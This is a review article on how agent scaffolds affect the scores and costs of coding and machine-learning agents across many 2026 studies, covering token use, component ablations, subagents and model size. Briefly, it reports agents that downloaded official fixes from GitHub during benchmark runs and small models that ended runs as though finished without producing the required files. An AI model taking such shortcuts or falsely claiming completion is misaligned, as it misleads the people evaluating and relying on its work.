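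*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), presented at ICML, ran two models in the scaffolds Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 command-line tasks, once each. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds. The 95% interval for the largest gap is 0 to 18 points, so 50 tasks are too few to tell whether changing the scaffold has no effect or a large one.

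### Thirty-five releases of one scaffold

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary development improves a scaffold. The study ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's command-line coding agent, with the same 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice per task. The releases resolved 30.5% of tasks on average, with a range of 23% to 39%. Scores did not rise significantly over successive releases (rank correlation with release order 0.21, p = 0.23), and one of the earliest releases reached the highest score.

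Some of that range is noise. The two runs gave the same result on 87.7% of tasks, so they disagreed on about six of 50. If all 35 releases were equally good, that much disagreement would produce a gap of roughly 10 points between the best and worst scores. The actual gap of 16 points suggests that some releases were better than others, but later releases were not consistently better.

Token use did trend upward, from about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest, a rise of more than 70%. The model took 18% more turns in the later releases, and the instructions and tool descriptions that the scaffold sends each time grew by 8%. One update, released a day after its predecessor, raised token use by 52% and left the resolve rate at 26%.

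The study covers only one scaffold and one model, and its ten-minute limit per task may have lowered the scores of releases in which the agent works for longer. It still shows that a team can add a lot to a scaffold without raising its score on this kind of test, though some additions, such as support for more languages, had other purposes.

### Equal scores at different costs

Many of the large scaffold effects in the literature are differences in token use. In Vats and Golev's study, an agent running Qwen 3.6 Plus used 28,142 tokens per solved task in Goose and 1,147,740 in OpenCode, about 40 times as many, but the pass rates were 48% and 50%. The order was the same with the second model, MiniMax M2.5.

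The ratio of 40 may be too high. Goose's total is about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 for each of its 18 turns. That is less than the roughly 800 tokens that mini-swe-agent's short instructions alone use at every step, and an agent normally resends its whole history each time. Goose's count therefore probably leaves out repeated text that OpenCode's includes. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting among the likely causes of the gap, although they consider the ratio robust.

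Tokens are also an imperfect measure of cost, because providers charge much less for text they have already processed and stored. Liu and Han cite one provider that charges 29% of the full price for this cached input and another that charges 3%. They found that, at the providers' own prices, the cost gap between scaffolds depended on the model. For Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost under 10% more than the cheapest. For GLM-5.3-Flash, it cost three to four times as much but did not solve detectably more tasks.

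This is partly because the scaffold affects both how much text is sent at each step and how many steps the model takes. mini-swe-agent sends the shortest instructions, but it used the most tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Flash because it never shortens its history and the model took 141 steps per task, compared with 104 in Claude Code. Dan and colleagues also found that the scaffold's effect on token use depends on the model. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, whereas GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in all three scaffolds.

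This explains much of the apparent contradiction at the start. When one scaffold reaches the same accuracy as another with half the tokens, the choice of scaffold has no effect on resolve rate but a large effect at a fixed price. Gundlach and colleagues measured the effect at a fixed price, while most of the small effects in controlled experiments are effects on resolve rate.

### What a fair comparison has to disclose

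Zhang and colleagues propose that every score come with a "Harness Card", a form that describes the scaffold's execution environment, tools, context handling, control loop, logging, checks and permissions. The studies above suggest some details that matter in practice:

- **Versions and settings.** Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted an average of 18 OpenCode releases a week, so a product name alone doesn't identify a scaffold. The model's version and its reasoning effort belong here too.
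- **The connection to the benchmark.** This includes the adapter and any software that translates between a scaffold and a model from another company.
- **Limits.** Readers need the caps on time, turns and response length, and the number of attempts that ended at each cap.
- **Network access.** In Liu and Han's early runs, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts downloaded the official fix from GitHub. A scaffold with better web tools would have gained from that without being better at repair.
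- **Repeated runs.** A difference between scaffolds means little without the difference between two runs of the same agent.
- **Cost.** Totals should include failed attempts and separate new input, cached input and output, with prices.

Zhang and colleagues say that separating the model's effect from the scaffold's takes at least two models in two scaffolds, with the tasks, environment, grading and stopping rules held constant. Whether that is enough depends on the claim. Hardy and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 1 to rate how well a ranking would hold up under new conditions. On HAL's nine benchmarks, rankings of complete agents score between 0.935 and 0.994, while rankings of the underlying models score between 0.148 and 0.841. A leaderboard can therefore be a good guide for choosing an agent even when it is a poor guide for comparing models.

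Adding tasks does little to close that gap. With an unlimited number of tasks and n scaffolds, Hardy and colleagues' measure for models becomes

reliability = σ²_model / (σ²_model + σ²_interaction / n)

where σ²_model is the variance of the lasting differences between models and σ²_interaction is the variance that comes from models suiting some scaffolds better than others. If the two variances are equal, one scaffold gives a reliability of 0.5 and three give 0.75, however many tasks there are. In the HAL data, even infinitely many tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.1, so evaluators who want to compare models would often do better to spend the money on more scaffolds.

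## Which parts of a scaffold improve results?

Comparing whole scaffolds does not show which component made the difference. Researchers isolate a component's effect with an ablation, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines as removing one component and rerunning the evaluation with everything else fixed. They can also add one component to a bare scaffold. The effect of a component can depend on which others are present.

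The results of two studies from autumn 2026 seem to conflict. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) found that a command line and a file system greatly help agents that build machine-learning systems, but that the search and multi-agent machinery engineers usually add brings no significant gain. Hu and colleagues added components to mini-swe-agent, and the full set raised its score by six to seven points on a benchmark where agents write whole programs.

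### A command line and file tools

Brilliantov and colleagues tested agents on MLE-bench, whose tasks come from past competitions on the website Kaggle. The agent receives data, trains a model on it and submits predictions, which the benchmark compares with the human leaderboard. The percentile is the share of human entries that the agent beats, and the medal rate is the share of competitions where it would have won a medal. Each agent had one A100 graphics processor and, unless noted otherwise, ran on the open model GLM 5.2.

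In the chat version, the model received the task and a summary of the data and replied with a complete program. The scaffold ran the program and, if it crashed, sent back the error so the model could try again. In the command-line version, the model could open the data itself, write files, run small tests and debug before one full training run. The model had six hours in both versions. Moving from chat to the command line produced the largest gain in the study. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 improved a lot, and even Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model, improved. Preview versions of the DeepSeek V4 models gained almost nothing, while the final versions, which had more training as coding agents, clearly improved. The value of a command line therefore seems to depend on the model's training, though the team offers this only as a hypothesis.

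Hu and colleagues measured what dedicated file tools add to mini-swe-agent, which already has a command line. Their benchmark, ProgramBench, has 200 tasks in which the agent rebuilds an existing program from scratch. The agent can run a compiled copy of the original, and the score reflects how many tests the new program passes. Adding tools for reading part of a file, writing a file, editing a passage and finding files by name raised the score by 4.6 points with Qwen3.7-Max and by 3.5 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A command line can do all of these things, so the tools probably helped by making common actions easier to get right. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), which covers 176 matched settings and four models, found that the choice of available actions changes how much code an agent writes at a time.

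### Searching among solutions

Many machine-learning scaffolds run an outer search. A program stores the solutions so far, picks one, and starts a new session to improve it. Brilliantov and colleagues gave four picking rules the same 24 hours. "Chain" always continues from the latest solution, "Greedy" continues from the one with the best validation score (the score on data the agent set aside for checking), and "Best-of-N" starts from nothing each time. "UCB1" balances good solutions against neglected ones by choosing the solution n with the highest value of

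R(n) = rank(n) / (N − 1) + 0.75 · √( ln(N + 1) / (k(n) + 1) )

- N is the number of solutions so far.
- rank(n) is the position of n, or of the best solution descended from it, when the program orders all solutions by validation score. The worst has rank 0.
- k(n) is the number of times the search has already built directly on n.

Suppose there are five solutions, and the search has refined the best one three times but has never refined the second best. The best scores 1 + 0.50 = 1.50 and the second best scores 0.75 + 1.00 = 1.75, so the search refines the second best next.

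The four rules hardly differed. The largest gap, between UCB1 and Best-of-N, was 2.7 percentile points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 6.6.

The team then removed the outer search. In this version, which it calls Malena, one session lasts all 24 hours, and the scaffold only prompts the model to continue when it stops early. The table gives the percentile of the submission with the best validation score, which is the one a user would pick, and that of the submission that was truly best on the hidden test:

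| Method | Picked submission | Best submission | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
| UCB1 | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Greedy | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| Chain | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Best-of-N | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |

Best-of-N found solutions as good as those of the long session but often picked the wrong one. The team thinks this is probably because each fresh session sets aside its own validation data, so scores from different sessions can't be compared directly. The long session keeps one validation scheme throughout. The long session also searched for solutions on its own. In a competition on identifying whales from photographs, the agent settled on a two-stage design in the first 17 of 80 recorded checkpoints and spent the rest improving parts of it.

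The long session won medals in 59.4% of competitions, 6.6 to 11.9 points more than the four search methods, and all four differences were significant. Some of that lead probably comes from small tools that the search methods lacked. The long session could register submissions, run jobs in the background, and check the hardware and the time left. Without background jobs and the hardware and time check, its medal rate fell to 50.6%, within the 48% to 53% range of the search methods. Removing only background jobs did not lower the rate, so the hardware and time check was probably the tool that helped. Unrequested reminders of the elapsed time, at four points in the run, cut the medal rate by 10.6 points.

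### Shortening the history

Hu and colleagues' context component moves long tool outputs into files and leaves a short preview in the prompt. If the history still grows too long, it trims old messages and finally asks a model for a summary. Adding it lowered the ProgramBench score by 4.9 points with Qwen3.7-Max and 3.9 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while prompt tokens fell by 54% and 77%. The team attributes the lower scores to the agent losing requirements and debugging details that it needed later.

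The component allowed 350,000 tokens of history, but the uncompressed agents sent an average of only about 38,000 tokens per step with Qwen and 71,000 with DeepSeek. So the final summary probably ran rarely, and the previews and trimmed messages probably caused most of the damage. With compression, the agents also stopped much sooner on average, after 62 steps instead of 104 with Qwen and 54 instead of 142 with DeepSeek, so some of the loss may come from doing less work.

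Brilliantov and colleagues tested the effect of summaries by forcing one whenever the long session reached 64,000 tokens, instead of the model's limit of one million. On ten difficult competitions, the scaffold summarised the history an average of 9.5 times per run and discarded about three quarters of it each time. The medal rate fell from 57.5% to 50.0%, a difference within the uncertainty of 40 runs per version. The runs that won a medal had gone through an average of three summaries first.

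*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* tested context management with four context window sizes and found that it makes runs longer without changing the agent's behaviour much. Longer runs are the benefit to expect when the history would otherwise overflow the window. In Hu and colleagues' runs, the history would mostly have fit anyway, so the agents had the drawbacks of compression without needing it.

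### To-do lists and written instructions

The to-do list in Hu and colleagues' scaffold brought small gains with both models and barely changed the number of steps. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* found that planning mainly affects where a run stops.

A skill is a file of instructions for one kind of work. The prompt lists only its name and purpose, and the model can load the full text as needed. Hu and colleagues wrote six skills for tasks such as diagnosing build errors and testing unusual inputs. The skills helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro more than Qwen3.7-Max, but they helped less than the file tools or the best subagents did. Brilliantov and colleagues wrote eight skills on general strategy in machine-learning competitions, such as building a simple baseline first, and found no gain. The percentile was 58.1 with the skills and 58.8 without them.

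Skills and indexes can help much more when they contain facts that the model would otherwise have to discover. *EngineAgent* (2026) describes an agent that modifies the software for running language models on devices such as phones. Its scaffold includes an index of how the layers of that software fit together, and skills with tested procedures for building and debugging on particular hardware. The full agent completed 9 of 12 tasks. Without the index it completed 3, and its average number of exploration turns rose from 42 to 271. Without the skills it completed 5, and compilation and debugging failures rose from 11 to 83. Twelve tasks are too few for precise estimates, but the extra turns and failures show where the agent had to work harder without that knowledge.

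### Planning without the model

An engineer can also write the planning as ordinary code. *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (Jung and Son, 2026) measures how much work this leaves for the language model in a version of Battleship. The player has 40 shots to sink ships covering 14 squares of an 8×8 board, may ask 15 questions, and gets false information 10% of the time.

Their scaffold has four layers. The belief layer maintains 500 possible arrangements of the ships, weighted by the evidence, and fires at the most probable square. The planning layer simulates each possible shot or question one step ahead and chooses the one that should narrow down the arrangements most. The reflection layer switches to another preset strategy when its predictions have been poor for several turns. In the last layer, a small language model may write the change of strategy instead. For comparison,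 the researchers also let language models play without any of these layers. Each player played 54 games:

| Player | Turns with a model call | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Belief only | 0% | 50.0% |
| Belief and planning | 0% | 74.1% |
| With reflection added | 0% | 55.6% |
| With revision by a model added | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout alone | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano alone | 100% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5-mini alone | 100% | 77.8% |

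Planning, which made no model calls, raised the number of wins from 27 to 40. The 95% intervals for the two win rates overlap slightly (37% to 63% and 61% to 84%), although Jung and Son describe them as separate. A simple test of the two proportions still gives a p-value of about 0.01, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

Nearly all of the drop after the planning layer came with a new rule for asking questions, so it does not show that reflection is harmful. The reflective versions used this rule and asked about 8 questions per game instead of 12. Under the new rule, with reflection installed but switched off, the agent won 57.4% of its games. Reflection helped on some boards and hurt on others by similar amounts.

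The scaffold could do so much because Battleship has exact rules and few possible actions, so a programmer can calculate the value of a move. Nobody can write a comparable calculation for an unfamiliar code repository. Jung and Son acknowledge that the game suits their method unusually well and that they used only one small model for revision. Even in Battleship, GPT-5-mini alone won about as often as the planning code, so a trained model could supply the same ability, though it would have to be called on every turn.

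### Subagents and parallel copies

Subagents produced both the best and some of the worst results in Hu and colleagues' study. Three specialised subagents, which observed the original program, compared its outputs with the new version's, and reviewed the final submission, raised the score by 5.9 points with Qwen3.7-Max and 4.5 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Five generic subagents, for requirements, architecture, coding, test writing and repair, lowered the score with both models, despite making many more tool calls.

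The specialised subagents addressed mini-swe-agent's tendency to run the original program either far too often or hardly at all before writing code. When rebuilding the data-processing tool jq, mini-swe-agent ran the original 133 times and passed 25% of the tests, while the full scaffold ran it 43 times and passed 68%. For the calendar program calcurse, the full scaffold raised the number of runs from 3 to 45 and the share of tests passed from 62% to 75%.

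Brilliantov and colleagues tested delegation on 14 competitions of medium difficulty. When the prompt encouraged the long session to use subagents, the medal rate went from 55.7% to 45.2%, a drop that was not significant. Three sessions running in parallel on the same machine had a medal rate of 52.4%. They found slightly better solutions than a single session, but the final choice among those solutions was worse. When the three sessions could message each other, the rate fell to 33.3%, a significant drop.

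A larger experiment suggests which tasks suit a team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. The researchers, from Google and MIT, gave every configuration the same tools and prompts and matched the total computation. Some teams had an orchestrator that handed out subtasks, some debated as equals, some did both, and some worked separately until a final step joined their outputs. The table shows average success rates on five of the six benchmarks:

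| Benchmark | One agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% |

Agents can research different parts of a financial analysis at the same time, such as company filings, news and operations. Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a short sequence of actions, each of which depends on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, placed the stones and crafted it. A team of agents assigned the recipe to one member, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, though only the crafting job was necessary, and used its budget on messages.

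Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula to predict performance. In it, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 · P

where P is the success rate of a single agent, measured in standard deviations from the mean. The effect is zero at P = 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that, the formula predicts that more agents make things worse. The 0.040 is very uncertain, with an interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the data barely determine where the threshold lies.

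Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, point out that the 0.236 term also fails the original paper's stricter statistical correction. They tested the rule on customer service, using about 7,950 simulated conversations about airlines, shops and phones. They compared a single agent with a team made up of an orchestrator, a database agent and a policy adviser. The team did worse in 12 of 13 valid combinations of model and subject, and scored 28 points lower on average across the main comparison. In two cases where the rule predicted a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without a cap on computation, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens. The size of the loss is specific to this team, which had a design fault. Its orchestrator planned without seeing the tool descriptions, and the database agent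 carried out only about a quarter of the write orders exactly.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for such results. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent has in its context, and M the messages that team members pass on, which they compute from C. Processing information cannot add to it, so

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

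where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A single agent could always write the same messages to itself and then decide as the team would. The argument assumes that the agent makes good use of its whole context, which a model with a very long history may not do. It also does not cover teams whose members collect new information, because their messages then contain facts that were never in C. That may be why teams did well at financial research.

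Other experiments with equal budgets mostly agree with the argument. *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026) reports that a three-role team scored 0.739, the same as a single agent, even when the team had two to three times the computation. *PACE* (2026) reviews such comparisons, including a study of 23 models and 5,500 runs in which debate between agents often tied with or lost to a simple majority vote. Training can also teach a model when to delegate, which these experiments with a fixed model do not measure.

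### The parts combined

Together, all of Hu and colleagues' components raised the score by 7.4 points with Qwen3.7-Max (from 42.9 to 50.3) and by 6.3 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro (from 45.1 to 51.4). These gains are smaller than the sum of the separate gains from file tools and specialised subagents, which was 10.5 points with Qwen3.7-Max and 8.0 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This is partly because the full set included the two components that hurt performance. The team did not report results for a version without those two.

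Brilliantov and colleagues compared their single session with four published scaffolds for machine-learning work. MLEvolve searches a tree of programs written in separate model calls. Arbor has a coordinator that assigns experiments to executors. AiScientist records its progress in files and can start subagents, and ScienceFlow runs parallel workers. All had the same hardware and 24 hours on 30 competitions. Medal rates, in per cent, were:

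| Scaffold | Kimi K3 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long session | 60.0 | 62.5 | 44.4 | 17.8 |
| Arbor | 60.0 | 45.8 | 50.0 | not tested |
| AiScientist | 52.2 | 47.1 | 45.6 | 20.0 |
| MLEvolve | 50.0 | 39.2 | 26.7 | 22.2 |
| ScienceFlow | not tested | 24.4 | 34.4 | not tested |

With GLM 5.2, the plain session significantly beat all four scaffolds. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, Arbor and AiScientist scored slightly higher than the plain session, but the differences were within the noise. The exception was Gemma 4 31B, the weakest model, with which MLEvolve's average percentile was 10.5 points above the plain session's. That difference was significant, but the medal rates were statistically indistinguishable. On 40 scientific research tasks from NatureBench, a newer benchmark, the plain session matched AiScientist and beat MLEvolve, which checked its score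 less often during a run.

With GLM 5.2, a run of the plain session used $12.12 of model computation, compared with $1.95 for AiScientist, because a single session resends its growing history at every turn. Renting the graphics processor for 24 hours adds between $24 and $85 to either total, so the plain session cost about 39% more overall with the cheapest hardware and 12% more with the most expensive. For an agent that needs no such hardware, the difference would be nearly sixfold.

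Brilliantov and colleagues list several limitations. The competitions are public, so models may have seen solutions in training, though the team found no sign of copying when it compared its agent's code with 1,350 real solutions. Its budget limited it to three or four 24-hour runs per task, and it tested few ways of coordinating agents. It may also have tuned its own system more carefully than the others, and a single setting can change results substantially. On ten competitions with DeepSeek V4 Flash, reducing the model's reasoning effort from maximum to medium raised MLEvolve's medal rate from 0% to 25%, because the search had time for 63 solutions per run instead of 18. The team used the better setting in its comparison.

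### Why the two studies differ

The two studies disagree mostly because they started from different scaffolds. Hu and colleagues began with the bare command line of mini-swe-agent. Brilliantov and colleagues built on OpenCode, which already has tools for reading, writing and editing files, a to-do list and subagents. In Hu and colleagues' tests with Qwen3.7-Max, OpenCode scored 51.7, slightly above their complete scaffold at 50.3. Hu and colleagues' components thus brought a bare scaffold almost to the level at which the other study began.

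The tasks differ too. An agent rebuilding a program has to discover hundreds of small behaviours that nobody has listed, and a subagent that compares outputs finds them systematically. An agent in a Kaggle competition can measure its progress with a validation score, so it has less need for a separate checker.

Hu and colleagues also ran their models with extended reasoning switched off, while Brilliantov and colleagues generally set it to the maximum. A scaffold that organises the work may help more when the model does not reason at length before acting.

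Finally, Brilliantov and colleagues could have missed gains as large as those Hu and colleagues measured. For three parallel sessions, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 3.2 percentile points to a gain of 6.1. But for encouraged delegation, it runs from a loss of 8.7 to a gain of 2.9, so delegation probably did not help as much as specialised subagents did on ProgramBench.

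## Do better models need less scaffolding?

Each part of a scaffold rests on an assumption about what the model can't do alone, as Anthropic notes in an account of its agents for building whole applications. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) adds that these assumptions go out of date as models improve. If training takes over work that the scaffold used to do, the gain from a large scaffold over a minimal one, with the same model in both, should shrink with each model generation, and researchers can test this.

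### Smaller gains on software repair

Hu and colleagues looked first at published results on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The table shows how many more points three larger scaffolds scored than mini-swe-agent with the same model. "Tools" is the leaderboard's name for one of these scaffolds. The 0.2 comes from Dai and colleagues' figures.

| Scaffold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4 Opus |
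|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 13.6 | 5.5 | 0.2 |
| SWE-agent | 9.6 | 4.1 | not listed |
| "Tools" | 10.4 | 7.5 | 5.6 |

Points are harder to gain as scores rise, but that explains only part of the decline. The gain from OpenHands still fell from 0.57 to 0.25 between the two Sonnet models when measured in log-odds.

Different teams submitted these results, so Hu and colleagues also ran their own experiment. They tested ten models on the same 300 issues from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer repair tasks, using both mini-swe-agent and the larger scaffold OpenCode. OpenCode's lead over mini-swe-agent fell from 6.0 points (18 issues) with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 points (8 issues) with Qwen3.7-Max. A change of ten issues could be run-to-run variation, but the lead narrowed gradually across five Qwen models, which is better evidence than the two end points.

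In OpenCode, every Qwen model took 36 to 38 steps per issue, but tool calls rose from 40 to 72 because the stronger models requested several actions at once. In mini-swe-agent, which allows roughly one command per step, Qwen3.7-Max needed 44 steps, compared with 90 for Qwen3.5-Plus.

Mathematics offers a more extreme example. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. "New Math from OpenAI" (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. About nine in ten problems led to no posted result, and a single prompt can still start a long run. The example shows how far a strong model can get without instructions tailored to each problem, but not whether the model would have solved more with a larger scaffold.

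### Larger gains on harder tasks

The trend reversed when Hu and colleagues moved from repair to open-ended work. On a sample of 70 ProgramBench tasks, only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode. They also used GitTaskBench, a set of 54 tasks in which the agent has to work out how to reach a goal with an existing code repository. There, the benefit began with Qwen3.6-Max among the Qwen models and DeepSeek-V3.1 among the DeepSeek models.

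The clearest comparison uses the same models and scaffolds on both kinds of task. The figures are OpenCode's lead over mini-swe-agent in points, with all 200 ProgramBench tasks:

| Model | SWE-bench Pro | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.7 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.6 | 7.3 |

Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks. Repair has a fairly fixed procedure and usually changes a few functions, while rebuilding a program can take tens of thousands of lines. They also suspect that developers have trained recent models specifically on repair tasks. If so, training has replaced the scaffolding for one popular kind of work, and the models may still need it for other work.

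*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* tested the prediction on GAIA's questions. Its author, Jason Starace, registered his hypotheses before collecting data, including one that the most capable models would be the least sensitive to the scaffold. He ran five models in a plain ReAct loop, in a scaffold with separate planner, actor and rater roles, and in one that writes a full plan before acting. The table gives the gap in points between the best and worst scaffold for the three Claude models, from weakest to strongest:

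| Model | Level 1 (easier) | Level 2 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |

Results on the easier questions fit the hypothesis that better models need less scaffolding, but those on the harder questions contradict it. On Level 2, Opus answered 56% of questions correctly in the plain loop and 84% with the three roles. The Level 2 gap was smaller for the other companies' top models, at 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5.

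The 28-point gap reflects differences in tools as well as planning, because the plain loop had a web browser while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. The two scaffolds with identical tools had nearly equal effects on Opus. A fault in Anthropic's interface also caused some requests to fail, mostly in the structured scaffolds. The table leaves those attempts out, and counting them as wrong answers halves Opus's gap to 14 points.

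Haiku's large gap between its best and worst scaffolds on Level 1 arose because the plan-first scaffold cut its accuracy to about 23%, far below its score in the plain loop. The gap therefore doesn't measure a gain from scaffolding. The easier Level 1 questions show that a badly suited scaffold can hurt a weak model more than a strong one, but not that weak models need more scaffolding.

### A threshold that moves with the task

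Hu and colleagues' DeepSeek results suggest how these findings might fit together. On SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode barely helped the oldest model, DeepSeek-R1, which stopped after an average of nine steps. OpenCode helped the intermediate versions more, but made almost no difference to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which solved 34.3% of issues in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-swe-agent. Hu and colleagues call this a threshold effect. A model has to be good enough to use a complex scaffold, and a much better model can do without it.

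Part of this pattern would appear even if a scaffold gave every model equal help. Suppose that it adds an amount s to the log-odds of success. A model that solves a share p of the tasks without it then solves

p′ = p·eˢ / (1 − p + p·eˢ)

With s = 1, a success rate of 2% rises to 5%, 50% rises to 73%, and 95% rises to 98%. The gain in percentage points is small at both ends and large in the middle.

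A strong model might solve 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, while a weak model solves 50% of the easy tasks and 2% of the hard ones. On the easy tasks, the scaffold would add 3 points for the strong model and 23 for the weak one. On the hard tasks, it would add 23 points for the strong model and 3 for the weak one. Testing only easy tasks would therefore suggest that better models need less scaffolding, while testing only hard tasks would suggest the opposite.

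Equal help can't be the full explanation, though. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved about a third of the repair issues, where the formula leaves plenty of room to improve, yet OpenCode added almost nothing. A model can stop benefiting from a scaffold on tasks it mostly fails, because the scaffold may not prevent its remaining errors. Some of the issues may also have been impossible for any agent to solve, since Dan and colleagues had to repair this benchmark before using it.

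### Very small models

In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) describe a scaffold they wrote for models of 1 to 9 billion weights, which can run on a single consumer graphics card. They argue that small models often lack knowledge about how to carry out a task, such as when the context window is about to overflow, when a claim to have finished is false, how many resources a step may use, and where the agent's authority ends. A large model supplies much of this itself. In their tests, gemma4:e2b, a model with about 2 billion weights, scored 0.82 out of 1 in Mingbird and 0.27 in the best of three other scaffolds. Most of its runs in the other scaffolds scored zero, and nearly all of them stopped within two minutes although they had at least ninety.

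*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) tested four small models in five scaffolds on 18 tasks. A program scored each run from 0 to 1 based only on the files the agent left behind.

| Model size (weights) | Mingbird | Pi | OpenCode | Goose | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 billion | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 1.9 billion | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
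| 3.7 billion | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 4.7 billion | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.15 |

OpenCode and Goose, which engineers designed around strong models, helped the smallest model little and the largest much more, which matches the first part of the threshold pattern. But the smallest model did well in Mingbird, so it was too weak for those particular scaffolds, not for scaffolding in general. Minimal scaffolds can also be hard to use. mini-swe-agent accepts only commands in an exact format, which these models often failed to produce. Wang and Huang also cite a study by Cho in which models with 2 to 3 billion weights sometimes did worse in a minimal command-line loop than with plain prompting.

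Whether larger models have less need for a specialised scaffold depends on which scaffolds are compared. Mingbird's lead over the next-best scaffold was 0.48 with the smallest model, then 0.18, 0.05 and 0.08 as model size increased, but the gap between the best and worst scaffolds went from 0.65 to 0.82. Wang and Huang conclude that four sizes can't settle the question. Some scores are zero and others are near the maximum, and the 3.7-billion model comes from a different family.

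The same people wrote both Mingbird and the tasks, so their interest in the result matters too. The smallest model's score in Mingbird was also unstable, at 0.66, 0.50 and 0.43 in three sets of runs with the same settings, but its lead over Goose held when the comparison was repeated.

Of the parts of Mingbird that Wang and Huang removed, the rule that blocks repeated actions mattered most. Without it, the smallest model's score dropped by 0.41, and the model left no files on eight of the 18 tasks. The checks that reject a false claim of completion, which Wang and Huang had considered central, had no reliable effect, although in their earlier study they had attributed a gain of 0.15 to a similar set. Across all the scaffolds, 127 of 357 usable runs left none of the required files, and 85 of those 127 ended normally, as though the agent had finished.

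### Strong models in unfamiliar scaffolds

If strong models simply outgrew their scaffolds, the choice would matter little at the top of the range. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five recent models in four scaffolds (OpenHands, DeepSeek Harness, Pi and openJiuwen) on three benchmarks. TUA-Bench covers general work in a terminal, ALE-CLI covers professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench 4 has hard command-line tasks. The gaps between each model's best and worst scores, in points, follow from their results:

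| Model | TUA-Bench | ALE-CLI | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7 | 10 | 27 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 14 | 16 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 10 | 6 |

The table lists the models by their best score on Terminal-Bench 4, from 60% for GPT-6 Astra to 10% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The results at both ends of the table fit a moving threshold. On TUA-Bench, where each model's best score is between 63% and 66%, the two strongest models varied least across scaffolds. On Terminal-Bench 4, the weakest model varied least because it failed nearly every task in every scaffold. ALE-CLI shows no clear order. Each Terminal-Bench task counts for 1.6 points and the score includes only one run of each, so some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

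Model strength alone doesn't explain Claude's 27-point gap, because GPT-6 Astra is about as strong and had a much smaller gap. The two models also did better in different scaffolds. Claude solved 57% of the Terminal-Bench tasks in OpenHands and 30% in Pi, while GPT solved 49% in OpenHands and 60% in Pi. Pi has few features and sets no default time limit on commands. GPT usually set its own limits, but across two of the benchmarks, 34 runs by the five models got stuck in a final command that never returned.

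Kimi K3 did best in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, apparently because Kimi often requested an edit without including the new text, and openJiuwen handled such errors better. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action, and it ended 48 of Kimi's runs for this reason. openJiuwen also let models continue after they hit the response length limit. It resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them later earned some credit.

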